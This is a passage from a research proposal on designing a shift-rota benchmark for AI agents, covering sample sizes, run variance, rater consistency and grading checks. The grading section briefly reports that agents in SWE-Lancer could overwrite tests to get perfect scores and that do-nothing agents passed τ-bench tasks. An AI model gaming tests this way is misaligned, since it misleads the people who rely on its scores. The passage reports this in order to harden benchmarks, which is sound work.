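n = ( z₁√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) )² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of runs in each group, and p̄ is the average of the two rates. Setting z₁ = 1.96 gives a 5 per cent chance of finding a significant difference when none exists, and setting z₂ = 0.842 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one. For a fall from 70 to 55 per cent, n is (1.342 + 0.570)² / 0.15², or about 163.

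Comparing two particular versions would therefore take 163 runs of each, but measuring the overall effect of one factor takes far fewer runs per version. *Optimizing cognitive-behavioral therapy for social anxiety disorder*, the plan for a trial with 16 combinations of treatments, explains that every participant contributes to the estimate for every treatment. In the rota experiment, four versions have dependencies and four don't, so 41 runs of each version are enough, or 328 in total.

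Detecting an interaction takes about four times as many runs, because an interaction is a difference between two differences. Detecting that dependencies lower the success rate by 15 percentage points more when absences change during the run would take about 163 runs per version, or 1,304 in total for each agent. Ge and colleagues put the average cost of testing an agent on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified at $350 to $500. At the same price per task, 1,304 runs would cost roughly $900 to $1,300.

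These figures assume independent runs. Repeated attempts at the same clinic are not independent, because some clinics are harder than others. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) acknowledges this about its own data, warning that 1,080 runs based on 24 tasks are not 1,080 independent problems. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the factor by which a sample must grow:

Design effect = 1 + ICC × (m − 1)

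Here m is the number of runs per task, and the ICC (intraclass correlation) is the share of variation in results that comes from differences between tasks. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) found ICCs from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA. With four runs per clinic, those values would raise the sample from 163 runs per version to between about 310 and 540. The increase would probably be smaller for the rota, because clinics built from one template should differ less than GAIA questions and because each clinic appears in all eight versions.

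For a fixed number of runs, using more clinics is better than repeating the same ones. Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that four runs on each of 100 tasks can give a standard error 68 per cent lower than 40 runs on each of ten. The rota experiment should therefore use 163 clinics and run each version once.

One run per version is weak evidence about any single clinic. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on all of SWE-bench Verified, and the same agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between runs. In one case, two attempts by the same model diverged after identical initial reasoning, even though the model was set to always choose the most likely next word. One attempt searched a single file and failed, while the other searched the whole folder and succeeded.

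Agents also sometimes fail to finish. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), agents finished some runs but not others in 42 per cent of the combinations of agent setup and task. The rota analysis should count unfinished runs as failures, because leaving them out would make the twelve-duty versions look too easy if agents ran out of time on those versions more often.

Before the main experiment, the researchers would need a pilot to find agents that sometimes succeed and sometimes fail. Twelve simple choices may be too easy for the strongest current agents, in which case the duties would need more demanding rules.

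### Predicting results on another benchmark

Even a clear effect in the rota experiment wouldn't show that the counts can predict failure on other tasks. To test this, researchers could fix the weights, apply them to a held-out benchmark, and compare the predictions with those from text length, difficulty labels, human time and rubric features like those of Ge and colleagues. Text length, labels and human time can each rank the tasks directly, but the rubric features need weights fitted on other benchmarks.

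*LiveClawBench* is a good candidate because some of its tasks change during the run, and its published records cover three attempts by each of 17 agents at every task. Raters would have to count the acts, dependencies and changes in each task, and skilled people would have to be timed doing the tasks. The benchmark would also need new difficulty labels, because the existing ones depend on the scores of one agent model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. This is the circularity Hackman warned about, and it probably helps explain why these labels predicted failure so much better than those in SWE-bench Verified.

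The evaluation should score each predictor by its AUC for each agent separately and by its rank correlation with task difficulty within the benchmark. Distinguishing strong agents from weak ones doesn't improve either score. Human time should be the baseline, since it tracked difficulty better than text features did in Krsteski and Meyer's study. *LiveClawBench* has 122 tasks apart from its safety tests, so a rank correlation would have a margin of error of about ±0.18, and only a large lead over human time would be convincing.

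### Raters, graders and shortcuts

The rota's designers can fix the number of acts, but raters of a new benchmark have to decide what counts as one act. Suppose a rater splits each duty into two acts, finding the person and saving the name, with the second depending on the first. The four-duty versions would then have 8 acts and 4 or 10 dependencies, and the twelve-duty versions would have 24 acts and 12 or 18 dependencies. Across the eight versions, the correlation between acts and dependencies would rise from 0 to 0.8, which would make their effects hard to separate.

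Written rules help only if raters apply them consistently. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* states that a cue counts only once, however often it is used, yet its scores for the two harder factory tasks seem to count some cues more than once. Two raters should therefore score the same tasks independently, and the researchers should check whether the predictions hold with each rater's scores.

Faulty grading is common. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed ten agent benchmarks and found flaws in the tasks of seven and in the scoring of seven. In τ-bench, a test of customer service agents, an agent that did nothing passed 38 per cent of the airline tasks. The changes requested in those tasks were impossible, so the grader accepted any run that left the records unchanged. In SWE-Lancer, a coding benchmark, agents could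 overwrite the tests and get a perfect score without solving any tasks.

Zhu and colleagues turned such lessons into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. For the rota, following the checklist would mean resetting the records before each run, keeping the answers where the agent can't reach them, and checking that the agent hasn't altered duties already filled in. An automatic solver should pass all eight versions, and an agent that does nothing should fail them all.

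A grading error could also make changes seem far more harmful than they are. If the grader used the absences recorded at the start, it would fail every agent that responded correctly to the changes. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) describes a check that would catch this error by replaying the reference solutions from the starting state with the scheduled changes applied. The paper's grader also accepts different results if they are equally valid, which would matter if two people tied for a duty.

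An agent may also take a shorter route than the designers planned. Instead of making twelve separate choices, it could write a short program that sorts every list and works out all the answers at once. *Dynamic Intelligence Ceilings* (2026) describes a task generator that rules out any solution shorter than the planned one. Banning programs would do something similar for the rota, but real agents can use them, so it would be better to allow them and record which runs used one. The main analysis should still include every run, because the agents that follow the planned steps may be the weaker ones. If extra duties lower success only in runs without a program, counting the acts a person would perform is a poor guide to difficulty for agents.

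The records can't show whether an agent failed because it made an early mistake or because it couldn't use a correct earlier choice. *Beyond Perfect APIs* (2026) separates kinds of complexity by giving agents a correct history of the earlier steps. In the rota, extra runs could start at duty 4 with the first three duties correctly filled in. A failure at duty 4 then couldn't be due to the agent's own earlier choices.

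The most obvious objection is that the clinics are artificial. All the information is on one form or in a message, and nobody refuses a duty. In *WorkWorlds* (2026), three agents did the same eight tasks in a simulated company, once with records that existed before the tasks and once with records that experts had selected for the tasks. The pass rate was 68.0 per cent with the existing records and 76.7 per cent with the selected ones, because agents found the evidence more often in the selected ones. Success rates on the rota would probably be too high for the same reason.

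It is harder to say whether dependencies would do more or less harm in a real office. Researchers could find out by making the location of the records a fourth factor, with the records either on the form or scattered across emails and files. This would double the number of versions to sixteen, but each version would need only half as many runs, so measuring the effect of each factor would take no more runs in total.
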